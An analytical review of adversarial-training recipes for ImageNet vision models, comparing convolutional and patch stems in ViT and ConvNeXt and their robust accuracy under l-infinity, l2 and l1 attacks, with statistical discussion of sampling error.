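### Why earlier recipes called for light augmentation

Debenedetti and colleagues gave nearly the opposite advice, which was to crop, flip and vary the colours of training images but leave out MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and random erasing. They also raised the attack radius gradually over the first ten epochs and used a weight decay of 0.5, ten times the usual value. They tested all sixteen combinations of the four heavy augmentations on 100 ImageNet classes with a small XCiT, a transformer whose blocks also contain convolutions. Light augmentation beat the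 full set by 3.8 points of robust accuracy. On full ImageNet, with a larger XCiT, switching to light augmentation added 9.4 points, while the higher weight decay added 3.0 and the gradual radius added 0.7.

The two recipes mostly disagree because they start from different weights. Debenedetti and colleagues trained from random ones, where heavy augmentation can make a run diverge. Singh and colleagues tried the light augmentation on pre-trained convolutional-stem models, with 50 epochs of adversarial training:

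| Augmentation | ConvNeXt-T ℓ∞ | ConvNeXt-T ℓ1 | ViT-S ℓ∞ | ViT-S ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop only | 42.2 | 19.7 | 44.3 | 23.2 |
| Light (crop, flip, colour) | 45.3 | 19.6 | 43.6 | 23.4 |
| Heavy | 47.5 | 24.6 | 44.0 | 25.9 |

So light augmentation is still a sound choice when training from random weights. With pre-trained weights, heavy augmentation is clearly better for ConvNeXt-T, but for ViT-S the differences under ℓ∞ are within sampling error.

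The higher weight decay that helped Debenedetti and colleagues hurts robustness in Singh and colleagues' recipe. A value of 0.5 cut the ℓ∞ robust accuracy of the convolutional-stem ConvNeXt-T from 47.5% to 27.5% and that of ViT-S from 44.0% to 37.2%, while 0.005 had almost no effect (47.2% and 44.0%). Debenedetti and colleagues suspected that strong weight decay worked for them because it replaced the regularisation they lost by dropping the augmentation. A network trained with both the augmentation and strong weight decay may be too constrained.

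Starting from pre-trained weights may make the problem worse. In the usual implementation of AdamW, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. At the peak rate of 0.001 and about 900 steps per epoch, a weight with no gradient updates to offset the decay would halve in about one and a half epochs with λ = 0.5, and in about fifteen with λ = 0.05. Strong decay could therefore erase much of what the network learned in clean training before adversarial training has replaced it, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

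Mo and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, MixUp and CutMix made ViT-B more robust and RandAugment made it less robust. They recommended SGD with a learning rate that drops in steps. On CIFAR-10, this gave ViT-B 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 46.2% for AdamW with a cyclic schedule, but on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the two were almost level (67.0% and 66.8%). Singh and colleagues used AdamW throughout. Since the convolutional stem nearly closed the gap between the two optimisers in ordinary training, SGD would be worth trying.

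### What newer recipes change

Adversarial training may work better if it does not start at the full radius. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, adversarially trained ordinary pre-trained networks on five smaller datasets. At the full radius of 4/255, the networks often learned nothing for many epochs. Accuracy began to rise around epoch 10 on one dataset, around epoch 25 on another and after epoch 30 on a third, and longer delays went with worse final results. They fixed this by starting with clean images and raising the radius linearly to its target later in training.

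For ConvNeXt, this schedule raised clean accuracy on a dataset of aircraft types from 7.6% to 78.4% and robust accuracy from 4.5% to 38.0%. On dog breeds, however, robust accuracy at the full radius fell from 31.6% to 26.3%, even though clean accuracy rose from 68.9% to 78.4%.

Singh and colleagues also start from non-robust weights, but their runs don't stall. This is probably because their networks have already been trained to classify the 1,000 ImageNet classes when adversarial training begins, while those of Ngnawé and colleagues had to learn new classes with a randomly initialised classifier. Gradually increasing the attack radius is an easy remedy for an ImageNet run that makes no early progress, and it matters more when the target is a new dataset.

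TRADES, an alternative to the usual adversarial training loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big),$$

where x′ is the attacked image. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean and the attacked version. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared the two losses across 40 pre-trained networks and six small datasets. TRADES did better overall, and significantly so in large models. Those results are for fine-tuning with little data, so they make TRADES a candidate for ImageNet rather than a correction to the recipe. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, set new ImageNet records by a different route, with far larger models and training sets.

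### How training runs fail

The most obvious failure is accuracy no better than guessing, which is 0.1% on ImageNet. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T from random weights with heavy augmentation, and it ended at 0.08%. Gradually increasing the perturbation radius did not fix this. Singh and colleagues' runs show that clean pre-training prevents this failure.

A longer learning-rate warmup may also help. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a ViT-S to 32.7% under the heavy augmentation that had made ViTs collapse for Bai and colleagues. They suspect that warming up for ten epochs instead of five made the difference.

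Exploding gradients also leave a network at chance level. In Mo and colleagues' experiments with ten classes, ViT-B and a ViT-S stayed at 10% accuracy, and the gradient norm rose sharply at the start of training. Clipping the norm to 1 brought them to 48.3% and 47.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Swin-B trained successfully without clipping. Singh and colleagues don't list gradient clipping among their settings, so it is a sensible first addition if the gradient norm jumps early in a run.

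Too much weight decay is harder to spot, because training continues but accuracy is poor. It can also make training collapse. Debenedetti and colleagues had to return to a weight decay of 0.05 for PoolFormer, a network that mixes positions by averaging neighbours, because training was unstable at 0.5.

Catastrophic overfitting is the most deceptive failure because the training figures look excellent. It occurs when the training attack takes a single step, as in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM moves every pixel value by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss. The network becomes distorted so that this one step no longer works, but attacks with several steps still succeed easily. *SORA* (2026) reports a small ViT trained with FGSM that correctly classified 57.0% of clean images, 82.4% of images attacked with FGSM and only 8.2% of images attacked with ten-step PGD.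 A network that does better on attacked images than on clean ones has almost certainly failed in this way.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another, earlier warning sign. Before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training examples, although it is meant to raise it. Adding random noise before the attack step reduces the risk of collapse without extra computation, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that even N-FGSM, a method built on such noise, fails at larger radii.

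*SORA* found that ViTs are generally less prone to catastrophic overfitting. One-step training can work at 4/255 on ImageNet, where a ConvNeXt-T that Singh and colleagues trained this way reached 46.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. But Debenedetti and colleagues had a problem milder than catastrophic overfitting with their largest XCiT. After one-step training, it was more accurate than the medium model under ten-step PGD but less accurate under APGD. Two-step training raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 43.8% to 47.6%.

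Checkpoints should be selected with a multi-step attack. Singh and colleagues selected checkpoints of their small models with one-step APGD, which is risky if training also uses one step. For the larger models they switched to ten steps, because the one-step attack gave several checkpoints nearly the same score.

### Fine-tuning to a larger radius

Networks trained at a perturbation radius of 4/255 can be the starting point for training at 8/255. Singh and colleagues trained three of their networks this way, for 25 more epochs with heavy augmentation. The learning rate peaked at epoch 5 at 0.0001, a tenth of the earlier peak.

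| Convolutional-stem model | Clean | ℓ∞ at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.7% | 33.2% |

The best earlier result was 28.7%, from a large XCiT that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained at 8/255 from random weights.

Much of this robustness was there before fine-tuning. A ConvNeXt-B that Singh and colleagues trained for 250 epochs at 4/255, without fine-tuning, scored 30.4% at 8/255 and 75.9% on clean images. The fine-tuned model is 2.8 points more robust and 4.2 points less accurate on clean images. However, it started from the 50-epoch version, whose accuracy at 8/255 was probably lower, so this is not a strict before-and-after comparison. A designer who needs only some protection at 8/255 may still prefer to use the 4/255 model without fine-tuning.

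Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned the 8/255 models on other datasets. ConvNeXt-B reached 54.8% robust accuracy on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, after 20 epochs. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* recommends the same approach, starting from a robust network, when compute is limited. With enough compute, it found ordinary supervised pre-training better.

### Testing at a higher resolution

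A network trained on 224×224 images can also process larger ones. Ordinary classifiers are often more accurate on larger images, but one would expect larger images to lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, because the attacker has more values to change and the limit on each change stays the same. A 256×256 RGB image has 196,608 values, 31% more than a 224×224 one.

Robust accuracy rose all the same. Singh and colleagues tested sizes from 192 to 384 pixels without any retraining, and every network did best at 256 or 288:

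| Network | Best size | Clean | ℓ∞ at 4/255 | Change in ℓ∞ from 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | 256 | 72.4% | 49.4% | +0.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 288 | 74.8% | 50.8% | +1.3 |
| ViT-S, patch stem | 256 | 69.9% | 44.2% | +0.2 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 288 | 73.7% | 49.3% | +1.2 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 256 | 76.6% | 55.8% | +1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | +1.2 |

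The networks recognise larger images better, and up to a point this outweighs the attacker's advantage. That advantage grows with the attack radius. For ConvNeXt-B at 8/255, testing at 256 pixels adds 0.6 points, but testing at 288 lowers the result by 0.6 and at 320 by 2.5. Under ℓ2 attacks, the gain is marginal if the radius grows in proportion to the image's side, which keeps the allowed perturbation per pixel constant.

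Reproducing this involves resizing the image with bicubic interpolation to the target size divided by 0.875, then cropping the centre. A ViT also needs its position vectors interpolated to the larger grid of patches. No training is necessary, but each prediction takes more compute. ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem needs about 7.6 billion FLOPs at 288 pixels, compared with 4.6 billion at 224. ConvNeXt-S with the same kind of stem reaches 52.4% at 224 pixels with 8.8 billion FLOPs, so a larger network is the better use of that compute if there is still time to train one.

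The stem affects how far one can raise the resolution. Singh and colleagues show in their conference slides that accuracy falls less steeply at the highest resolutions with a convolutional stem than with a patch stem.

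## How much the stem adds against the attack used in training

Under ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, the convolutional stem adds several points of robust accuracy to a small ViT. For ConvNeXt, the gain is at most one point, and the patch stem does better under some training conditions. Most of the evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained eight networks with both kinds of stem.

### The matched pairs

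The three small networks were each trained with four recipes, each of which adds one element to the recipe above it. Each entry lists the ℓ∞ robust accuracy in percent with the patch stem, the same accuracy with the convolutional stem, and the gain in points.

| Training recipe | ViT-S | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 31.8 → 34.4 (+2.6) | 31.7 → 33.5 (+1.8) | 37.1 → 37.6 (+0.5) |
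| + clean pre-training | 39.1 → 44.3 (+5.2) | 38.9 → 41.8 (+2.9) | 41.6 → 42.2 (+0.6) |
| + heavy augmentation | 39.2 → 44.0 (+4.8) | 38.5 → 42.1 (+3.6) | 46.5 → 47.5 (+1.0) |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 44.0 → 48.1 (+4.1) | 44.2 → 45.9 (+1.7) | 48.6 → 49.5 (+0.9) |

For ViT-S, switching from a patch stem to a convolutional stem helps as much as training six times longer. The convolutional-stem model reaches 44.0% accuracy against the training attack after 50 adversarial epochs, and the patch-stem model takes 300 epochs to match it. The convolutional-stem model uses 150 passes per image, or 250 including the clean training of the new stem, and the patch-stem model uses 900.

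For ViT-S, the convolutional stem's gain shrinks only from 4.8 points at 50 epochs to 4.1 at 300, which suggests that the stem does more than speed up convergence. For Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, the gain halves from 3.6 points over the same period. Part of that 50-epoch gain reflects the patch-stem version's trouble with heavy augmentation, which cut its clean accuracy from 68.0% to 64.5% and left the convolutional-stem version at 69.5%. After 300 epochs, the patch-stem version had recovered to 69.0%.

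An image misclassified before any attack also counts as a failure under attack, so better clean accuracy tends to raise robust accuracy. After 300 epochs, the patch-stem ViT-S classifies 69.2% of clean images correctly, and 63.6% of those remain correct under attack. With the convolutional stem, the figures are 72.5% and 66.3%. If the second figure had stayed at 63.6%, robust accuracy would be 46.1%, so about half of the 4.1-point gain comes from classifying more clean images correctly and half from losing fewer of them to the attack. In ConvNeXt-T, clean accuracy rises by only 0.3 points, and nearly all of the small gain comes from losing fewer images to the attack.

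The convolutional stem's advantage grows slightly when the networks are tested at higher resolution. With each network at its best image size, the gap widens from 4.1 to 5.1 points for ViT-S and from 0.9 to 1.4 for ConvNeXt-T, but stays at 1.7 for Isotropic ConvNeXt-S. The convolutional-stem versions of ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T do best on larger images, which require more computation per prediction.

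The larger networks have matched pairs only at 50 epochs, with clean pre-training and heavy augmentation:

| Network | Parameters with the new stem (millions) | ℓ∞ with the convolutional stem | Gain over the patch stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22.8 | 44.0% | +4.8 |
| ViT-M | 39.5 | 48.8% | +1.6 |
| ViT-B | 87.1 | 52.6% | +2.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | 47.5% | +1.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.3 | 52.4% | +0.10 |
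| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8 | 54.4% | +0.04 |

On a test set of 5,000 images, a gain of 0.10 points is five images and a gain of 0.04 is two. The one-point gain for ConvNeXt-T therefore disappears at the next size up. Singh and colleagues also say that the stem did not improve the ℓ∞ robustness of ConvNeXt-B. Larger ViTs still gain, though less than ViT-S does.

Their most robust network at 224 pixels, a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem and 250 epochs of adversarial training, reached 56.1%. Only the convolutional-stem versions of the large networks were trained that long, so there is no equivalent patch-stem result to compare it with. Given the tie at 50 epochs, no part of the 56.1% can safely be credited to the stem.

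### Where the 5.8-point lead comes from

The most robust ConvNeXt-T that Singh and colleagues trained reached 50.2%, and the earlier one by Debenedetti and colleagues 44.4%. The new model has a different stem, so it is easy to read the 5.8 points as the stem's doing. Intermediate models make it possible to divide them up:

| ConvNeXt-T | ℓ∞ | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Patch stem, light recipe, 110 epochs, 1 attack step | 44.4% | |
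| Patch stem, new recipe, 50 epochs, 2 attack steps | 46.5% | +2.1 |
| Patch stem, 300 epochs | 48.6% | +2.1 |
| Convolutional stem, 300 epochs | 49.5% | +0.9 |
| Convolutional stem, 300 epochs, 3 attack steps | 50.2% | +0.7 |

The recipe accounts for 4.2 points, or nearly three quarters of the lead, the stem for 0.9, and the third attack step for 0.7. The order of the stem change and the longer schedule hardly affects this split. Changing the stem at 50 epochs instead would have added 1.0 points, and the longer schedule would then have added 2.0. The contribution of the third attack step is less certain because Singh and colleagues report no patch-stem model trained with it.

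For ViT-S, the stem accounts for a much larger share of the gain, 4.1 of 10.2 points. Debenedetti and colleagues had reached 37.9% with a patch stem. The new recipe raised that to 44.0%, and adding the convolutional stem raised it to 48.1%.

In the abstract of the published paper, Singh and colleagues say that small changes to architecture and training significantly affect robustness, and they call the new stem the most notable architectural change, without distinguishing ViT from ConvNeXt. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, goes further and reports that the stem significantly improves the robustness of both. Under ℓ∞ attacks, that is a fair description of ViT-S, but it is doubtful that the difference for ConvNeXt exceeds chance.

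### How large a difference has to be

The standard error of about 0.7 points for a single network is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy (near 50%) and n is the number of test images (5,000). If two networks were tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference between them would be √2 times as large, or 1.0 points, and no ConvNeXt gain in the tables would be clearly distinguishable from sampling error.

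Both networks face the same 5,000 images, however, which allows a sharper comparison. Images that both classify correctly under attack, or that both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the discordant images matter, those on which one network succeeds and the other fails. If b images go to the first network alone and c to the second alone, then

$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

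Suppose that exactly one of the two ConvNeXt-T versions is correct on 10% of the 5,000 images, or 500. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then √500/5,000, or about 0.45 points. A gain of 0.9 points would mean that the version with the convolutional stem is correct on about 272 of those 500 images and the other version on about 228. That gain is two standard errors, which is around the usual threshold for statistical significance.

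The result depends on the share of discordant images, which Singh and colleagues do not report:

| Discordant images | Standard error (points) | ConvNeXt-T's 0.9 points, in standard errors | ViT-S's 4.1 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32 | 2.8 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 2.0 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 1.4 | 6 |

The ViT-S gain holds under any plausible assumption, but the ConvNeXt-T gain might not. Singh and colleagues have released their robust models, so anyone with enough computing power could settle this part of the question by running AutoAttack on both and counting the discordant images.

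The four positive results for ConvNeXt-T (0.5, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.9) could still be luck, because all four pairs were tested on the same images. If those images happen to suit the convolutional stem, they can shift all four comparisons in the same direction.

Sampling error also leaves out the randomness of training. Retraining with a different random seed changes the initial weights and the order of the images, which produces a slightly different network. Singh and colleagues report a single run for each entry, so their tables can't show how much results would vary between runs.

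*MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best available estimate of how much accuracy varies between training runs. It reports three ImageNet runs of a patch-stem ViT-S trained with its own method, in which accuracy under PGD averaged 42.44%, with a standard deviation of 0.08 points. If ConvNeXt-T varied as little, two runs of the same design would typically differ by about 0.1 points, and a gain of 0.9 points would be much larger than that.

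That estimate is uncertain, though, because it comes from only three runs, which used a different network and a different form of pre-training. Assuming a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be as high as 0.5 points, and a gap of 0.9 points between two single runs would then be unremarkable. Training each ConvNeXt-T version three or more times would be a better use of computation than testing another variant of the stem.

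### Does extra clean training explain the gain?

The networks in each matched pair share the same adversarial training recipe. In three of the four recipes, however, the convolutional-stem networks had 100 additional epochs of clean training beforehand, which may account for some of the gain.

The extra training did not give the convolutional-stem networks a better starting classifier, since their clean accuracy stayed slightly below that of the patch-stem networks. It could still have helped in some way that clean accuracy does not measure. Giving the patch-stem networks 100 more clean epochs as well would test this directly, but Singh and colleagues report no such run.

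They do report three other comparisons in which the convolutional stem had no such advantage. The table shows its gain over the patch stem in points of ℓ∞ accuracy, always after 50 adversarial epochs, with the usual recipe in the last row:

| Clean training before adversarial training | ViT-S | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for either version | +2.6 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Downloaded weights for both, but the convolutional stem random | +4.1 | not reported | −0.3 |
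| The same 100 epochs for both, basic augmentation | +6.4 | +2.3 | −3.1 |
| Downloaded weights for both, plus 100 epochs for the convolutional stem only | +4.8 | +3.6 | +1.0 |

The second row comes from the stem-design trials. These favored the patch stem, because the patch-stem network began with a fully trained stem and the convolutional-stem network with a random one. The convolutional stem still raised ViT-S from 39.2% to 43.3%, so extra clean training can account for at most 0.7 points of the usual 4.8-point gain.

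With a randomly initialized convolutional stem, ConvNeXt-T reached 46.2% accuracy, slightly below the 46.5% it reached with a patch stem. The convolutional stem took the lead only after the clean training stage raised accuracy to 47.5%. The stem may help but need to be trained first, or the gain may come entirely from the additional epochs. The published runs are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

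In the same trials, ConvNeXt-T reached 47.6% from a random stem when the first convolution had a 7×7 kernel instead of a 3×3 one, and 47.4% with a 5×5 kernel. Both results are about a point above the patch stem without any clean stage. Singh and colleagues suggest that the additional computation was responsible, but clean training nearly removed the differences between stems. A one-point difference in ConvNeXt-T can evidently depend on details such as kernel size and clean training.

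The third row is from the preprint of their paper. Both versions of each network had 100 epochs of clean training with random cropping only, then 50 adversarial epochs. The convolutional stem raised ViT-S from 30.4% to 36.8%, its largest gain under any recipe, but lowered ConvNeXt-T from 41.6% to 38.5%. Singh and colleagues suspect the starting weights caused the drop, since ConvNeXt-T had reached only 74.2% in clean training with the convolutional stem, against 77.1% with the patch stem. The robust accuracies are a little too high for both stems because they were measured with only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Still, the 3.1-point loss is more than twice ConvNeXt-T's largest gain anywhere, so the patch stem is the safer choice for a ConvNeXt when good clean pretraining isn't possible with the convolutional stem.

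Singh and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, replacing the convolutional stem of InternImage-T with ConvNeXt's patch stem. InternImage-T is the smallest version of InternImage, a recent convolutional network whose kernels can shift their sampling points to suit the image. The new stem started from random weights, so this time the patch-stem version had 50 extra epochs of clean training. It then reached 82.8% clean accuracy, compared with 83.5% for the original. After 50 epochs of adversarial training, both versions scored 47.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, and their clean accuracies differed by only 0.2 points.

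The extra clean epochs thus favour the convolutional stem in the ConvNeXt-T pair, where it leads by 1.0 points, and the patch stem in the InternImage-T pair, where the two stems tie. If the two networks behave alike, both results would fit a benefit of about half a point from the convolutional stem and another half point from the extra epochs. They would also fit no benefit from either, with the 1.0-point lead due to sampling error.

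Extra computation is a second, smaller possible confound. The stem adds 8% to the FLOPs of ViT-S, and a larger network is usually more robust. With the patch stem, going from ViT-S to ViT-M raises computation from 4.61 to 8.01 billion FLOPs and robust accuracy from 39.2% to about 47.2%. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of computation between those sizes, the stem's extra 0.38 billion FLOPs would account for about 1.1 points of its 4.8-point gain. The same estimate for ConvNeXt-T, with ConvNeXt-S as the larger network, gives about a quarter of a point of the 1.0-point gain. Both estimates are rough, because the ViT-M started from weights trained under a different clean recipe.

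### Results from other groups

The nearest thing to an independent replication is the work of Xu and colleagues, although they were not testing stems. They developed a form of pre-training that hides 75% of an image's patches, attacks the visible ones and trains the network to reconstruct the clean original. It also penalises the mutual information between the attacked image and the network's internal representation, so that less of the perturbation gets through. After 800 epochs of this they trained the networks adversarially in the ordinary way. To show that the method works on several architectures, they applied it to ViTs with and without a convolutional stem. In one version the stem took part in the pre-training, and in the other it did not. These are the AutoAttack results at 4/255 after 300 epochs of adversarial training:

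| Network | Patch stem | Convolutional stem, not pre-trained | Convolutional stem, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 46.10% | 48.44% | 48.09% |
| ViT-B | 54.28% | 54.04% | 55.08% |

A convolutional stem adds 2.3 points to ViT-S in the original comparison and 2.0 points when the stem and trunk go through the same pre-training in both networks. The second figure is more useful because it removes the original's confound. The choice of training attack matters little for the patch-stem ViT-S, which stays between 45.90% and 46.16% across the three attacks that Xu and colleagues tried on it.

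The gain is about half of the 4.1 points that Singh and colleagues found at the same training length. It shrank only because the patch-stem network improved from 44.0% to 46.1%, while the convolutional-stem network stayed close to 48%. The new pre-training and the convolutional stem may partly fix the same weakness. For a ViT-S with strong pre-training, choosing a convolutional stem over a patch stem should therefore add about two points.

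Xu and colleagues list a patch-stem ViT-S from a third group, trained for 300 epochs with three attack steps, at 43.7%, almost the same as the 44.0% of Singh and colleagues' baseline. That baseline was therefore not necessarily poorly trained.

For ViT-B, the replication is inconclusive. The convolutional stem loses 0.2 points in one version and gains 0.8 in the other, and sampling error could explain either result. Singh and colleagues found a gain of 2.6 points at 50 epochs, and the difference in training schedule could be the reason. They cite a patch-stem ViT-B that Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 300 epochs. It reached 53.5%, only 1.2 points below the convolutional-stem ViT-B that Singh and colleagues trained for 250 epochs. The two models were trained with different recipes, but the comparison also suggests that little of the stem's advantage remains in a ViT-B after long training.

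One entry in the tables of Xu and colleagues suggests the opposite, but it is probably mislabelled. They list Singh and colleagues' patch-stem ViT-B at only 50.30% after 300 epochs, which would put the stem's gain at 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues report 50.0% for that network after 50 epochs and say they used the long schedule only for large models with a convolutional stem.

As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have published a matched comparison of the two stems in ConvNeXt on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T only with the patch stem, and it reached 48.76%, slightly above the 48.6% of Singh and colleagues. Tests on the older ResNet-50 do not settle whether the convolutional stem helps, because their results conflict. Croce and Hein found that a patch stem left the model's ℓ∞ robustness almost unchanged, while *Robust Principles* (2023) reports a clear advantage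 for a convolutional stem.

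## How much the stem adds against attacks not used in training

The convolutional stem improves accuracy far more under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks than under the ℓ∞ attacks used in training. In ConvNeXt-T, it usually adds about ten points under each of ℓ2 and ℓ1, but at most one point under ℓ∞. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 gains are much smaller in the largest networks and depend partly on the training recipe.

### Why ℓ∞ training may not protect against other norms

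An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2 can change individual values by more than an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 can, even though the largest ℓ∞ shift is three times as long as the ℓ2 limit allows. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, the ℓ2 budget would move each by only 1.3/255, which the network already withstands. But if the attacker divides the whole budget equally among fewer than about 16,000 values, 11% of the total, each moves by more than 4/255. For an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 75, the threshold is about 4,800 values, or 3%.

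A linear classifier shows why this matters. If its score is the sum of the inputs x_i times weights w_i, the most that each attack can change the score is

$$\ell_\infty:\ \epsilon_\infty\sum_i|w_i|,\qquad \ell_2:\ \epsilon_2\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2},\qquad \ell_1:\ \epsilon_1\max_i|w_i|,$$

as long as the pixels have room to move. Suppose one classifier gives every input a weight of 1/150,528, and another gives 100 inputs a weight of 1/100 and ignores the rest. The weights add up to 1 in both, so an ℓ∞ attack changes both scores by the same 0.016. An ℓ2 attack changes the first score by 0.005 and the second by 0.2. An ℓ1 attack changes them by 0.0005 and 0.75. Training against ℓ∞ attacks gives no reason to prefer the first classifier, although it is far safer in the other norms.

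Two deep networks can have similar accuracy under the type of attack used in training but very different accuracy under others. In their 2022 study of architecture components, Croce and Hein tested a ResNet-50 and a patch-stem ViT-S that Bai and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The two models had similar accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, at 36.7% and 35.6%. Under ℓ2 attacks the ResNet scored 15.6% and the ViT 40.1%, and under ℓ1 attacks they scored 3.1% and 21.7%. A designer therefore has to measure accuracy under unseen attacks separately.

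### The small networks

Singh and colleagues tested every matched pair in all three norms, and never trained on ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks. These are the ℓ2 results, with the patch stem first, then the convolutional stem, and the gain in points:

| Training recipe | ViT-S | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 35.5 → 39.2 (+3.7) | 20.8 → 40.0 (+19.2) | 28.9 → 40.2 (+11.3) |
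| + clean pre-training | 34.5 → 47.1 (+12.6) | 38.3 → 46.2 (+7.9) | 42.4 → 42.4 (0.0) |
| + heavy augmentation | 37.3 → 47.1 (+9.8) | 36.5 → 47.2 (+10.7) | 38.1 → 47.8 (+9.7) |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 37.5 → 50.4 (+12.9) | 36.6 → 49.2 (+12.6) | 38.0 → 48.4 (+10.4) |

The ℓ1 results follow much the same pattern:

| Training recipe | ViT-S | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
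| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 15.1 → 20.4 (+5.3) | 4.0 → 23.8 (+19.8) | 8.8 → 18.6 (+9.8) |
| + clean pre-training | 12.6 → 23.2 (+10.6) | 17.0 → 26.9 (+9.9) | 18.9 → 19.7 (+0.8) |
| + heavy augmentation | 16.2 → 25.9 (+9.7) | 17.7 → 28.9 (+11.2) | 14.9 → 24.6 (+9.7) |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 15.1 → 26.7 (+11.6) | 14.9 → 27.9 (+13.0) | 14.9 → 24.5 (+9.6) |

On 5,000 images, a ten-point gap is far larger than sampling error, and higher clean accuracy explains little of it. After 300 epochs, the patch-stem ConvNeXt-T still correctly classifies under ℓ2 attack 52% of the images it classifies correctly without an attack. The figure for the convolutional-stem version is 67%, although the two models' clean accuracies differ by only 0.3 points. For ViT-S, higher clean accuracy accounts for about 2 points of the 12.9-point gap.

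The extra clean training of the convolutional-stem networks doesn't explain the gain either. In the first row of each table, neither version had clean training, and the convolutional stem still scored higher in all three networks. In the stem-design trials, which skipped the extra training, it raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 38.1% to 47.8% under ℓ2 attacks and from 14.9% to 27.7% under ℓ1 attacks.

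Not every convolutional stem had this effect. With a 7×7 kernel in the first layer instead of a 3×3 one, ConvNeXt-T reached only 38.8% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks in the same trials.

### When ConvNeXt-T gains nothing

With clean pre-training and basic augmentation, the convolutional-stem and patch-stem versions of ConvNeXt-T both score 42.4% under ℓ2, and the 0.8-point difference under ℓ1 is within sampling error. Heavy augmentation raises the convolutional-stem version's score by 5.4 points under ℓ2 and 4.9 under ℓ1, but lowers the patch-stem version's by 4.3 and 4.0 points, respectively.

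So the patch-stem network in the best-known comparison is a weak baseline for unseen attacks. The earlier ConvNeXt-T by Debenedetti and colleagues, also with a patch stem, did much better against them:

| ConvNeXt-T | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch stem, light recipe, 110 epochs | 44.4% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Patch stem, new recipe, 300 epochs | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| Convolutional stem, new recipe, 300 epochs | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

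With a patch stem, switching to the new recipe gains 4.2 points under ℓ∞ but loses 7.3 under ℓ2 and 6.9 under ℓ1. With a convolutional stem, the new recipe beats the older network by 3.1 points under ℓ2 and 2.8 under ℓ1. The convolutional stem's gain under these two norms is therefore about ten points when both stems use the new recipe, but closer to three when the best available networks are compared.

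The training recipe also matters for ViT-S. Singh and colleagues list the patch-stem ViT-S by Bai and colleagues, trained for 100 epochs with one-step training, at 41.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 21.8% under ℓ1. It is more accurate than Singh and colleagues' own patch-stem ViT-S in both norms, although its ℓ∞ accuracy is 7.5 points lower. The convolutional-stem ViT-S is still more accurate than Bai and colleagues' model, by 9.0 points under ℓ2 and 4.9 under ℓ1.

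The older recipes differ from the new one in attack strength, augmentation, starting weights and training length, and it is unclear which of these differences helped. Attack strength may contribute a little, since accuracy rose by 1.0 points under ℓ2 and 1.6 under ℓ1 when Singh and colleagues trained the patch-stem ConvNeXt-T with plain PGD instead of the stronger APGD. Training a convolutional-stem ConvNeXt-T with the light recipe would show how much of the gain comes from the stem alone, but Singh and colleagues report no such run.

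### The larger networks

These results come from the same 50-epoch runs as the ℓ∞ comparison across model sizes.

| Network | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 37.3 → 47.1 (+9.8) | 16.2 → 25.9 (+9.7) |
| ViT-M | 49.0 → 50.6 (+1.5) | 29.2 → 28.1 (−1.1) |
| ViT-B | 52.1 → 54.4 (+2.2) | 33.1 → 31.2 (−1.9) |
| ConvNeXt-T | 38.1 → 47.8 (+9.7) | 14.9 → 24.6 (+9.7) |
| ConvNeXt-S | 43.8 → 50.9 (+7.0) | 19.5 → 25.6 (+6.1) |
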